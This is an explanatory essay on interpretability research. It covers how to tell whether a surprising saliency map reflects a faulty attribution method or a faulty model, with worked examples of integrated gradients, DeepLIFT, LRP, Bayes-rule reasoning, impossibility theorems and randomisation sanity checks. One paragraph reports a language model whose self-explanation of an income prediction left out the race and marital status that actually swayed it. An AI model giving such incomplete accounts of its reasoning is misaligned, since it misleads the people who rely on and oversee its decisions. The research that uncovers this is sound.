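# Telling a faulty explanation from a faulty model in interpretability research

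## Why a surprising explanation may have several causes

Interpretability research studies how trained machine-learning models reach their outputs. A model here is a network with a very large number of numerical settings, which training has adjusted until inputs such as photographs lead to suitable outputs such as the names of objects. Nobody writes down the rule the network ends up following, and there are far too many settings to read one by one. Researchers therefore use explanation methods, which take a model, and usually one input, and return a claim about how the model got from that input to its output. The claim may be a picture, a sentence, a set of scores or a diagram of the parts of the network that produced the output. Doctors, lenders and engineers may act on the claim, so it matters whether it is true. When it contradicts what they expected, they have learned something about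 either the model or the method, but they cannot tell which from the claim alone.

An attribution, a common kind of explanation, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For a photograph, researchers draw the scores as a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels are the ones that mattered most. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced an attribution method called integrated gradients and applied it to a network that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, the map highlighted pixels on both the butterfly and the leaf.

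The method begins with a baseline picture that carries no information, usually an all-black one, and fades it in small steps into the real photograph. At each step it computes a gradient for every pixel, meaning the rate at which the network's score for "cabbage butterfly" would change if that pixel alone changed slightly. It averages the gradients over all the steps and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's value in the photograph and its value in the baseline:

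attribution of pixel *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* dα

Here *F* is the network's score, *x* is the photograph, *x′* is the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1 along the path from the baseline to the photograph. The attributions of all the pixels add up to the photograph's score minus the baseline's score.

The bright leaf has two simple explanations. The network may really use the leaf, or it may rely on the insect alone, with the method's arithmetic wrongly assigning some of the credit to the leaf. Sundararajan and colleagues took the first view and offered the photograph as a case where context contributes to the prediction. That is a sensible guess, since caterpillars of this species feed on cabbages and their relatives, but the same map is compatible with both explanations.

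An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, whether or not the computation is sensible. It is plausible if it looks right to people, even if it is unfaithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that research on language processing often confused the two, and they concluded that human judges should have no part in testing for faithfulness. Judges who need an explanation don't understand the model well enough to mark it right or wrong, so they can only report whether it convinces them. If a bright leaf strikes people as odd, that makes the explanation less plausible but doesn't show whether it is faithful.

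Researchers use "faithfulness" in different ways. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, uses it for how well an explanation reflects the true relationships in the data. If an explanation correctly states that an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's printed tag, it is unfaithful in Li's sense, because the tag has no real bearing on disease. In Jacovi and Goldberg's sense it is faithful, and the fault lies with the classifier. Someone trying to debug a model needs Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but it is hard to measure because researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly and have to rely on proxies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary by task and model.

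### Where the error may lie

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that it is "hard to tease apart" errors that come from the model and errors that come from the attribution method, and they found no experiment that could do it. One popular test randomly changes the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the network's output drops. A large drop is supposed to show that the method found the pixels that mattered. However, the output may drop only because the altered pictures are unlike anything in the training data. If someone scrambles the leaf in a picture and the score for "cabbage butterfly" falls, the score may have depended on the leaf, or it may have fallen because the network was not trained on pictures of butterflies on coloured static. The altered data are therefore a third possible source of error, alongside the model and the method. This difficulty led the three researchers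 to design their method from axioms, which are formal properties that any attribution should have. They claimed only that axioms can exclude artefacts of the method, not those of the data or the network.

Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. In the butterfly photograph, this test would penalize the method for highlighting the leaf even if the network does use the leaf. The box reflects what people expect the network to use, which may differ from what it has learned. Li generated 10,000 artificial credit scores from a simple formula, trained several models that all predicted the scores with low error, and explained each with SHAP, a widely used attribution method based on game theory. In the formula, the share of available credit in use matters slightly more than missed payments (25 against 24). The explanation of one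 neural network reversed the order (22.6 against 25.4). This may be an error of SHAP, as anyone who knew the formula would be inclined to think, but it may equally be an accurate account of a network that fits the scores well with a slightly different function.

Sometimes the model is at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues also applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given biological target. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although their neighbours differed, which no chemist would expect. The researchers then examined the network's design and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. Atoms of the same type, with the same number of bonds of each type, therefore had to contribute identically. The attribution correctly reflected a defect in the network, but the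 researchers had to examine the design to establish this. For most surprising explanations, including the one about the leaf, the network's design does not reveal the cause.

### An unexpected computation need not be a defect

If the map is faithful and the network does use the leaf, nothing is necessarily wrong. People rely on surroundings too. In *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019), both human observers and a neural network recognised small objects better when the background matched the object, and both did worse when it clashed. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024) gives examples of context both helping and misleading. The owners standing beside a dog may tell a viewer which dog it is, whereas the snow around a cheetah, photographed after a rare snowfall in South Africa, wrongly suggests a snow leopard.

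Image backgrounds contain information that a classifier can use. *Noise or Signal* (2020) trained classifiers on backgrounds alone, and they reached around 40 to 50% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%. Because these classifiers had nothing else to learn from, the result does not show how much an ordinary classifier relies on backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) moved objects from their natural surroundings onto plain black, white or noisy backgrounds, and accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points across models. Part of the fall may be due to the artificial look of the pictures rather than the loss of context. *Noise or Signal* avoided this problem by comparing two sets of pasted pictures, one with backgrounds from the object's own category and one with backgrounds chosen at random. Both sets had the same traces of editing, so only the match between object and background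 differed.

A cue becomes a defect when it produces wrong answers. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected real photographs of bird feeders with no bird in sight and found that classifiers consistently labelled them "hummingbird". The feeder is a spurious feature because it goes with the right answer in the training pictures but is not a sound reason for it. The same experiment would work for the butterfly. If the network labels photographs of bare cabbage leaves "cabbage butterfly", it has a fault that needs repair. If it does not, it is free of that fault, but the map may still be faithful, because a leaf may raise the score only when something white and winged is sitting on it.

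Without such an experiment, a plausible explanation does not establish that the model has a defect. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) describes a photograph of a jay that a classifier labelled "little blue heron". A method that explains predictions in words returned "wetland habitat", and most of the training pictures of that heron do show wetlands. The explanation is plausible, and the method did better than the methods it was compared with on 100 misclassified images per model. But a person who had never seen the classifier would probably also mention water if asked why it might mistake some bird for a heron. For this photograph, painting out the wetland and running the classifier again would give stronger evidence than the explanation's plausibility.

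### Misreports that look right

People investigate explanations that surprise them. They don't check a map that highlights the butterfly, even though it may be just as false as one that highlights the leaf. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" here, because the law attaches consequences to reasons that the model didn't use.

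Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation than without one doesn't establish that the explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words in the text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though none of the highlights accurately describes what the model did.

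*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that, overall, language models' explanations of their own answers do help people predict what the models will do, but it also records failures. In one case, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a person's income and explained the prediction without mentioning race or marital status, although its prediction changed when the researchers varied those attributes. A reader would have found nothing odd in the explanation, and the omission came to light only because the researchers ran this test.

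In a related experiment, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to depend on an artificial signal. They then asked 200 people to use explanations to decide whether they would recommend a model for use. Participants who had not been warned about the signal did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. Because the experiment tested people and explanations together, it does not show which was responsible for the failure. It does suggest that waiting for an explanation to look strange is a poor way to find defects.

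### Four ways for a method to go wrong

"The method is at fault" can itself mean several things. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes four. The title alludes to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead fish, and the paper reports similar false findings for networks with random weights. It treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the model. One puts a range of questions to the model, such as what happens to the score if a certain region goes dark, and compares its answers with those that the explanation implies. The quality of an explanation *e* is then its average error:

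*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(the model's answer to *q*, the answer implied by *e*)

where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. A low value means that the explanation is a good guide to the model, at least for the questions asked.

Estimation error arises because a method works from limited samples and somewhat arbitrary settings. For example, a method that blanks out random patches of the photograph might mark the leaf on one run and miss it on the next. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted form fits badly, so the lowest attainable *L* is high. For example, a method that has to give every pixel a separate score cannot express a rule such as "white wings count only against green". A mismatch between quantity and claim occurs when a researcher measures one thing but makes a claim about another. For example, someone may show that a simple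 classifier can detect a leaf from the network's internal activity, then claim that the network uses leaves to recognise butterflies.

The paper describes the remaining fault, non-identifiability, as the deepest. It occurs when several incompatible explanations fit the model equally well. An example from Sundararajan and colleagues illustrates it and can be adapted to the butterfly. Suppose the network's score is the smaller of two numbers, one measuring the evidence of wings and the other the evidence of a leaf. Both start at 0, and in the photograph the wings reach 1 and the leaf reaches 3, so the score is 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the wings, because the wing number is the smaller one along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 3) and so it alone limits the score. A rival rule from the economics of cost-sharing introduces the two numbers one after the other, in each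 possible order, and averages the results. Whichever comes second raises the score from 0 to 1 and gets the credit, so the wings and the leaf each receive half. Both answers add up to 1, as they should. Whether the explanation highlights the leaf therefore depends on the choice of rule, and the three researchers concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". More samples would reduce estimation error but would not settle which rule to use. The same paper on dead salmons also describes this problem in work on circuits, the subnetworks that researchers propose as responsible for a behaviour.

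Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, classify failures differently, by whether they arise in the system or in the user. System failures are misleading explanations, where the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful, and contradictory ones, where parts of one explanation, explanations of similar inputs, or the outputs of different methods conflict. User failures are explanations in a form the user did not want, "counterintuitive" explanations that go against an expert's knowledge, and explanations that the user misreads because of a cognitive bias. The bright leaf, if faithful, would count as counterintuitive. They add that a counterintuitive explanation need not be a failure, since it may expose a flaw in the model or teach the expert something new.

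The typology helps researchers choose a remedy once they know the cause. It is less useful for finding the cause, because they must already know whether a map is faithful before they can classify it. Bove and colleagues acknowledge that different causes can produce the same symptom. When explanations differ sharply between two similar pictures, the method may be sampling at random, the model's behaviour may really change abruptly between the two, or the user's measure of similarity may not match the model's.

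They appear to contradict the critics of attribution on one point, because they regard methods defined by a fixed formula, including gradient-based ones, as faithful by design. By that standard, integrated gradients cannot misreport the leaf as long as the computer calculates the integral correctly. This is partly right, since the integral is a fact about the network. But people almost always look at a saliency map to learn whether the network relies on the leaf, and a correct integral can accompany a false answer to that question. Most of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish the value of the integral from the claim about what the network relies on.

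### How far a surprising map should change a belief

If a map can light up the leaf for several reasons, the practical question is how much it should raise one's confidence that the network uses the leaf. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, answers it from three numbers. The prior is the probability that the network uses the leaf, as judged before anyone sees the map. The hit rate is how often the method marks a feature that the model does use. The false-alarm rate is how often it marks a feature that the model does not use. Then:

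probability that the network uses the leaf, given a marked leaf = (prior × hit rate) / (prior × hit rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

This example uses illustrative figures that nobody has measured for this network: a prior of 10%, a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 networks use the leaf, and the method marks it in 80 of them. The other 900 do not use it, and the method marks it in 180 of those. So 260 maps show a bright leaf, but only 80 of them, about 31%, come from networks that use it. Although the method is correct 80% of the time on either kind of network, a bright leaf is still more likely to be a false alarm than a hit. If the false-alarm rate is 2%, there are only 18 false alarms, and the probability that a bright leaf is a hit rises to about 82%.

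| Prior | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability that the network uses the leaf, given a marked leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| 10% | 100% | 20% | 36% |
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 82% |
| 10% | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| 36% | 80% | 20% | 69% |

When the prior is low, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching every real case. The hit rate matters more when the map leaves the leaf dark. With the first row's figures, such a map lowers the probability from 10% to about 3%. If the hit rate were only 30%, the probability would fall only to about 9%.

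Surveys of many classifiers can suggest a prior. For *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), paid workers judged five visual features for each of 1,000 ImageNet categories. They deemed 630 of the 5,000 category-feature pairs (about 13%) spurious, and 357 categories (about 36%) had at least one spurious feature. The right prior therefore depends on whether one asks about a particular cue or about any spurious cue. Bove and colleagues note that people ask for explanations especially when a model's output looks abnormal to them. Models examined for that reason are probably not a fair sample.

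Estimating the hit rate requires models known to use a feature, which in practice means building that reliance in. Estimating the false-alarm rate requires models known to ignore the feature, or untrained networks with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues trained some models to rely on a signal and others to ignore it. They counted a classifier as reliant if adding the signal to other pictures switched its prediction to the associated category more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then compared each attribution map with the map that would be correct for a reliant model. In a dog-breed task with an added text tag, integrated gradients scored 0.79 for similarity on reliant models and 0.77 on models that ignored the tag. The gap was wider on hand X-rays, with scores of 0.67 and 0.46. These scores measure similarity between images, so they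 can't be used directly as probabilities in Bayes' rule. But if a map looks nearly the same whether or not the model uses the tag, its hit rate and false-alarm rate must be close, and seeing the map should barely change a researcher's estimate of whether the model uses the tag. When the signal was a blurred background, every attribution method they tried struggled to reveal it, so a map that shows no sign of the blur would be weak evidence that the model ignores it.

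*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a family of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP, and for any sufficiently flexible class of models, the worst-case hit rate cannot exceed the worst-case false-alarm rate. When the two rates are equal, the formula leaves the prior unchanged, as in the fourth row of the table. Because the worst case may be rare, the paper also reports tests on networks trained on real data. On images, every method tested did about as well as guessing. Those tests concerned whether small changes to a single pixel affect the output, which is a narrower question than whether a whole leaf does, so the result should not be applied directly to the leaf. Hit and false-alarm rates always belong to a particular population of models and kind of feature, and using them for a new case assumes that the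 case is similar.

Other tests give evidence about the model without using an attribution method. Examples include editing the leaf out of the picture and replacing part of the network's internal activity. These tests need their own precautions, such as the check for unnatural images, but they do not depend on the hit rate of a saliency map.

Running a second attribution method to see whether it agrees is less helpful. If the two methods made their mistakes independently, with the first row's rates, agreement on the leaf would raise the probability from 31% to 64%. But many methods share parts, so they can make the same mistakes. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, and a simpler method, gradient times input, multiplies by the pixel itself. With a black baseline, both give a fully black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network does with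 it. They could therefore both miss a network's use of the black wing spots that help people recognise a white butterfly.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, show that such methods can make the same errors. They pasted a dog into pictures of scenes and adjusted its pixels until adding it left the network's output almost unchanged. Most of the methods they tested, including integrated gradients, still gave that region much more credit with the dog than without it in over 80% of the pictures. The plain gradient, which isn't multiplied by the input, was one of two exceptions. The dog was a deliberately hard case, so 80% doesn't estimate how often false alarms occur on ordinary leaves. Suppose that a second method repeats the first method's false alarms 80% of the time and its hits 90% of the time. Agreement then raises the probability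 that the first method is right from 31% to only 33%. Testing the network on photographs of bare cabbage leaves wouldn't depend on the calculations these methods share. If the network labelled them "cabbage butterfly", that would support the first map much more than a second map could.

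## Mathematical requirements an explanation method should meet

An explanation method is a written procedure, so researchers can study it without understanding the network it is meant to explain. They can apply it to a network small enough to work out by hand and check whether the explanation is correct. A single failure proves that the method can produce wrong explanations, but not that a particular map, such as the one with the bright leaf, is wrong. The requirements below are the axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues, and several of the small networks also come from their paper.

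### Accounting for the change in output

Sensitivity concerns an input and a baseline that differ in only one feature. If the network's outputs for the two differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution, because nothing else can have caused the difference. The plain gradient fails this requirement on a network with a single input:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) therefore outputs 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 and 1 at the input *x* = 2. The output rises in step with *x* until *x* reaches 1, then stays flat. The gradient at *x* = 2 is therefore 0, which gives the only feature no credit for a rise that it alone produced. Gradient times input also gives it no credit, since 2 × 0 is 0.

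Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole journey from the baseline. The path is *x* = 0 + α(2 − 0) = 2α, with α running from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so its average is ½. The last step multiplies this average by the distance travelled:

attribution of *x* = (2 − 0) × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. If the software takes the gradient at the corner *x* = 1 to be 0, this example comes out at 0.8 with 10 equal steps and 0.98 with 100. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to get within 5% of the integral. They advise users to compare the sum of the attributions with the change in the network's output.

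This check relies on completeness, the requirement that the attributions add up to that change. With completeness, the size and sign of an attribution show how much the feature contributed to the rise or fall. In the molecule study, for example, the researchers could report that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of one prediction score and all other pairs −3%. Integrated gradients gives 0 to any feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline. If only one feature differs, completeness therefore assigns it the whole change, which guarantees sensitivity.

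Bilodeau and colleagues note that the original completeness result for integrated gradients is false in general and holds only under stronger conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example of a network that outputs the larger of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two numbers are equal all along the straight path from baseline to input, so the function has a corner at every point on the path and no gradient to average.

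### Irrelevant features and combined models

The dummy requirement covers the opposite error. If the output never depends on a feature, whatever values the other features take, that feature must receive a score of 0. If a method gives it any other score, the error comes from the method, not the network. However, few pixels are likely to be completely irrelevant to a trained image classifier, so the requirement seldom applies directly to a real saliency map.

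Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of models should be the same weighted sum of the models' attributions. For example, if a bank averages the outputs of two credit models, the attributions for the average should be the average of the two models' attributions.

When a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, completeness, dummy and linearity together require each feature's attribution to equal its effect at its present value minus its effect at the baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, extend this result to nearly linear models. Under a continuity condition, any method that meets the three requirements must stay close to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline. They conclude that the requirements are too restrictive. But their bound loosens as the model becomes more curved, and it allows large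 differences between methods for a strongly curved network.

### Two networks with the same outputs

Implementation invariance requires a method to give identical attributions to two networks that produce the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, so internal details should not matter. Training may also arrive at one version or the other merely because of its random starting point. Their example uses these two networks:

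*A*(*x₁*, *x₂*) = ReLU(ReLU(*x₁*) − 1 − ReLU(*x₂*))

*B*(*x₁*, *x₂*) = ReLU(ReLU(*x₁* − 1) − ReLU(*x₂*))

The two formulas agree term by term when *x₁* is at least 1, and both give 0 when it is smaller. Both networks output 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (3, 1).

The attribution method DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), replaces the gradient at each ReLU with a finite difference, which is the change in the ReLU's output between baseline and input divided by the change in the ReLU's own input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues show in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that the method amounts to multiplying these ratios back through the network, as one would ordinary gradients.

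In *A*, the inner ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged, so their ratios are 1. The outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, a ratio of ½. So *x₁* receives 3 × ½ = 1.5 and *x₂* receives −1 × ½ = −0.5. In *B*, *x₁* − 1 rises from −1 to 2 while its ReLU's output rises from 0 to 2, a ratio of ⅔. The outer ReLU has a ratio of 1, so *x₁* receives 3 × ⅔ = 2 and *x₂* receives −1.

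In both networks, part of the rise in *x₁* has no effect because it falls below a ReLU's threshold. *B* applies the threshold to *x₁* alone, so DeepLIFT reduces only *x₁*'s attribution. *A* applies it after combining the two inputs, so DeepLIFT reduces the size of both attributions. Multiplying finite differences gives the right result along a single chain, because the intermediate changes cancel, but it can give the wrong result where branches meet. Gradients obey the chain rule in both cases. Along the straight path to (3, 1), both networks have gradients of 0 for the first half, then 1 for *x₁* and −1 for *x₂*, so integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to *x₁* and −0.5 to *x₂* in both networks.

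| Method | Scores for *x₁* and *x₂* in *A* | Scores for *x₁* and *x₂* in *B* | Same for both networks? | Adds up to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | No | Yes |
| Gradient times input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | Yes | No |

Small details of a rule can determine which requirement it breaks. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes shares of it back, layer by layer, to the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the same figures for LRP as for DeepLIFT. LRP produces these figures if the constant −1 is left out when calculating the shares. Ancona and colleagues analyse a version that includes such constants and prove that it equals gradient times input on networks whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs. That version treats *A* and *B* alike but breaks completeness.

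Newer versions of LRP still have this problem. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines AttnLRP, a version adapted for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. AttnLRP splits the credit equally between the two factors at each multiplication, so the scores can depend on the order of multiplication, even though the order doesn't change the product. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the scores for 2, 3 and 4 are 6, 6 and 12 when it multiplies the first two numbers first, but 12, 6 and 6 when it starts with the last two.

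Such differences are a fault if the question is how the output depends on the inputs, because the true answer is the same for both networks. Someone asking how each network computes its output may want different answers. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares two systems that add numbers on a clock face. One stores a table with a separate answer for every pair of numbers, and the other applies one rule to all pairs. They make the same predictions with the same confidence, but changing one table entry affects one pair, whereas changing the rule affects all of them. On a clock with five hours, the table allows 100 independent small changes to the predictions and the rule allows only 4. A method that satisfies implementation invariance must give both systems the same attributions, so it cannot show which one has memorised its answers.

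*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) similarly defends LRP and related methods, which depend on a network's structure by design because they explain how signals pass through it. To explain the function the network computes, the paper recommends first rewriting the network in a standard form without changing its outputs.

This defence does not excuse every difference. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) adds two neurons to an image classifier whose output does not depend on some regions of the picture. The neurons collect activity from those regions and cancel each other out, so the outputs stay the same. A version of LRP that follows only positive contributions then moves nearly all the credit to those regions. Even someone interested in the mechanism would need to know that the two neurons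 cancel, and the map does not show this.

### Where the axioms stop deciding

Two methods can meet all five requirements and still disagree. In the example of the wings and the leaf, the score is min(*x₁*, *x₂*), where *x₁* is the wing number and *x₂* is the leaf number. For the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the wings, while the Shapley-Shubik method from economics splits it equally between the two.

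Sundararajan and colleagues add a symmetry requirement, under which two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values should receive equal credit. The wings and the leaf play interchangeable roles in this function, but their values are 1 and 3, so the requirement does not apply. Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that preserves symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that others have since found counterexamples, and prove that integrated gradients is unique under several different sets of axioms. Anyone who prefers the equal split can still reject one of the extra axioms.

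Each answer is correct for some question. Raising the wing number slightly would raise the score, but raising the leaf number would not, which fits the answer from integrated gradients. Removing either would bring the score down to 0, which fits the equal split. Integrated gradients also has an awkward jump, from giving the wings everything at (1, 1.01) to giving the leaf everything at (1.01, 1). The Shapley-Shubik method avoids the jump, but an exact calculation has to cover every possible order of the features, which is infeasible for a photograph with 10,000 pixels. It also runs the network on mixtures of photograph and baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data.

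Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. When it does, it seems more useful to ask what one wants to know about the network, since people have clearer views about that than about axioms.

### The choice of baseline

The baseline (0, 0) stands for a picture with neither wings nor leaf. If we instead use (1, 0), a picture with the wings but no leaf, only the leaf differs from the baseline, and both methods give it all the credit. With the baseline (0, 3), both give all the credit to the wings. The network and the photograph are the same throughout, but each time the methods measure what was added to a different starting picture.

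*A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) notes that adding a constant to every input can change the result of integrated gradients but not that of the plain gradient. Suppose an engineer adds 1 to every input of the earlier one-input network *f* and makes the network subtract 1 first. The input 2 becomes 3, and the output is still 1. But a baseline of 0 now corresponds to −1 on the old scale, where the output is −1. The attribution therefore rises from 1 to 2, although the network treats every example as before. Moving the baseline to 1 restores the original attribution.

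Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A low score is not enough because a doctored picture of a microscope may score zero for "elephant", yet using it as the baseline for a picture of an elephant may leave traces of the microscope in the map. A black picture and a picture of random noise both meet the recommendation, though the researchers note that black may give cleaner edges. Cleaner edges can make the map more plausible, but they do not make it more faithful. Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the average of the data, random training examples and a blurred copy of the input.

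Bilodeau and colleagues tried two baselines for integrated gradients on networks trained on real data. Setting every feature to its average generally gave worse results than setting every feature to its minimum, though both were often close to guessing. They see no way to know the right baseline in advance without detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

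Ancona and colleagues distinguish local attribution, which describes the effect of tiny changes to the input, from global attribution, which compares the input with a baseline. They imagine a model in which capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. If someone puts 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the capital and the second for 10,000. But each additional unit invested adds 10 to the capital if it goes into the second and only 1.05 if it goes into the first. Similarly, raising the input of the network *f* from 0 to 2 adds 1 to the output, which is the global attribution that integrated gradients gives. Moving *x* from 2 to 1.5 or 2.5 doesn't change the output, so the gradient of 0 is the correct local attribution.

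The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues concern questions about a model's behaviour near the input, such as whether the output changes when a pixel becomes slightly brighter. They apply to every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. They assume that the feature can vary continuously in a range around its present value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside that range, as a black baseline does for a bright pixel. They also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

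Two small models show how the proof works. The input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the explanation should show whether the output changes as *x* moves between 0.8 and 1.2. Model *C* outputs 0 everywhere. Model *D*'s output falls in a straight line from 0 at *x* = 0 to −0.2 at *x* = 0.8, then climbs with a slope of 1, passing through 0 at *x* = 1. A complete method must give both models an attribution of 0 − 0 = 0, although *C* ignores the feature and *D* responds to it throughout the range. Whether a reader takes 0 to mean "ignored" or "used", the reading is wrong for one of the models. The general proof does the same for any two local behaviours by adjusting the function between the baseline and the input until the attributions match, so the worst-case hit rate cannot exceed the worst-case false-alarm rate.

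The theorems therefore rule out any guarantee that rests on the attribution alone and covers every network in a rich class. They do not rule out guarantees that also use knowledge about the training data or the learning procedure, which might make functions like *D* rare. They also do not cover the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliable for detecting sensitivity to small enough changes. For linear models, all the methods they consider recover the model's behaviour exactly.

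Complete and linear attributions can also fail outside the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues study curves of the form *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. If the baseline distribution is centred on zero and wide enough, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at *x* = 1 differs from the sign of the slope for more than a quarter of the curves. In their experiments on tabular data, such as credit applications and wine measurements, integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of these tasks, but the tests varied each feature by up to a tenth of its range, which suits local methods.

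*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which arises when features are strongly correlated. If wings and leaves nearly always appear together in the training pictures, two equally accurate networks may rely on them to different degrees. No single ranking of all the features can then be faithful to both networks. So if the map changes after retraining, both maps may be correct.

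Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about local behaviour by stating the question precisely and then running the network many times on altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the question is whether a 5% change in a single pixel can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect such a response with probability above 90% and never raise a false alarm. For ten pixels at once, such as a small watermark, the same reliability takes roughly 20,000 trials.

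## Testing saliency maps on randomised networks

Nobody knows the correct map for a full-sized image classifier, so researchers cannot check one by hand as they can with a two-input network. They can, however, destroy what the network has learned and see whether the map changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) built two tests on this idea. One replaces the network's weights, the numerical settings adjusted in training, with random numbers. The other retrains the network on wrong labels. If the map of the butterfly photograph stays the same in these tests, it cannot show what the original network had learned about butterflies.

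### Randomising the weights

The first test starts from a trained network and its map for one picture. The researcher gives random weights to the top layer, the one nearest the output, makes a new map for the same picture and compares it with the original. The researcher then repeats this with each layer below in turn, until no learned weights remain. In a variant, the researcher randomises a single layer and leaves the others unchanged, to find out which layers the map depends on. Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, from top to bottom in 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

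The researchers measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which order the pixels of each map by score and compare the orders. One kept the signs of the scores, and the other ignored them so that strong evidence against a category counted the same as strong evidence for it. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. As a baseline for unrelated maps, the researchers compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

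The test covered the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and several methods designed for image networks. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, where each channel responds to some visual pattern anywhere in the picture. It adds up the channels' activity, weighted by how strongly the category's score depends on each one, which gives a coarse map. Guided Backpropagation calculates the gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU, which gives sharp, attractive maps. Guided GradCAM multiplies the maps from these two methods together.

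Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps hardly changed on any of the networks, even after all the learned weights had been randomised. The researchers also used Guided Backpropagation on a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. The resulting map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a copy of the network with random weights. A radiologist who saw only the second map would have had no reason to suspect that it came from an untrained network.

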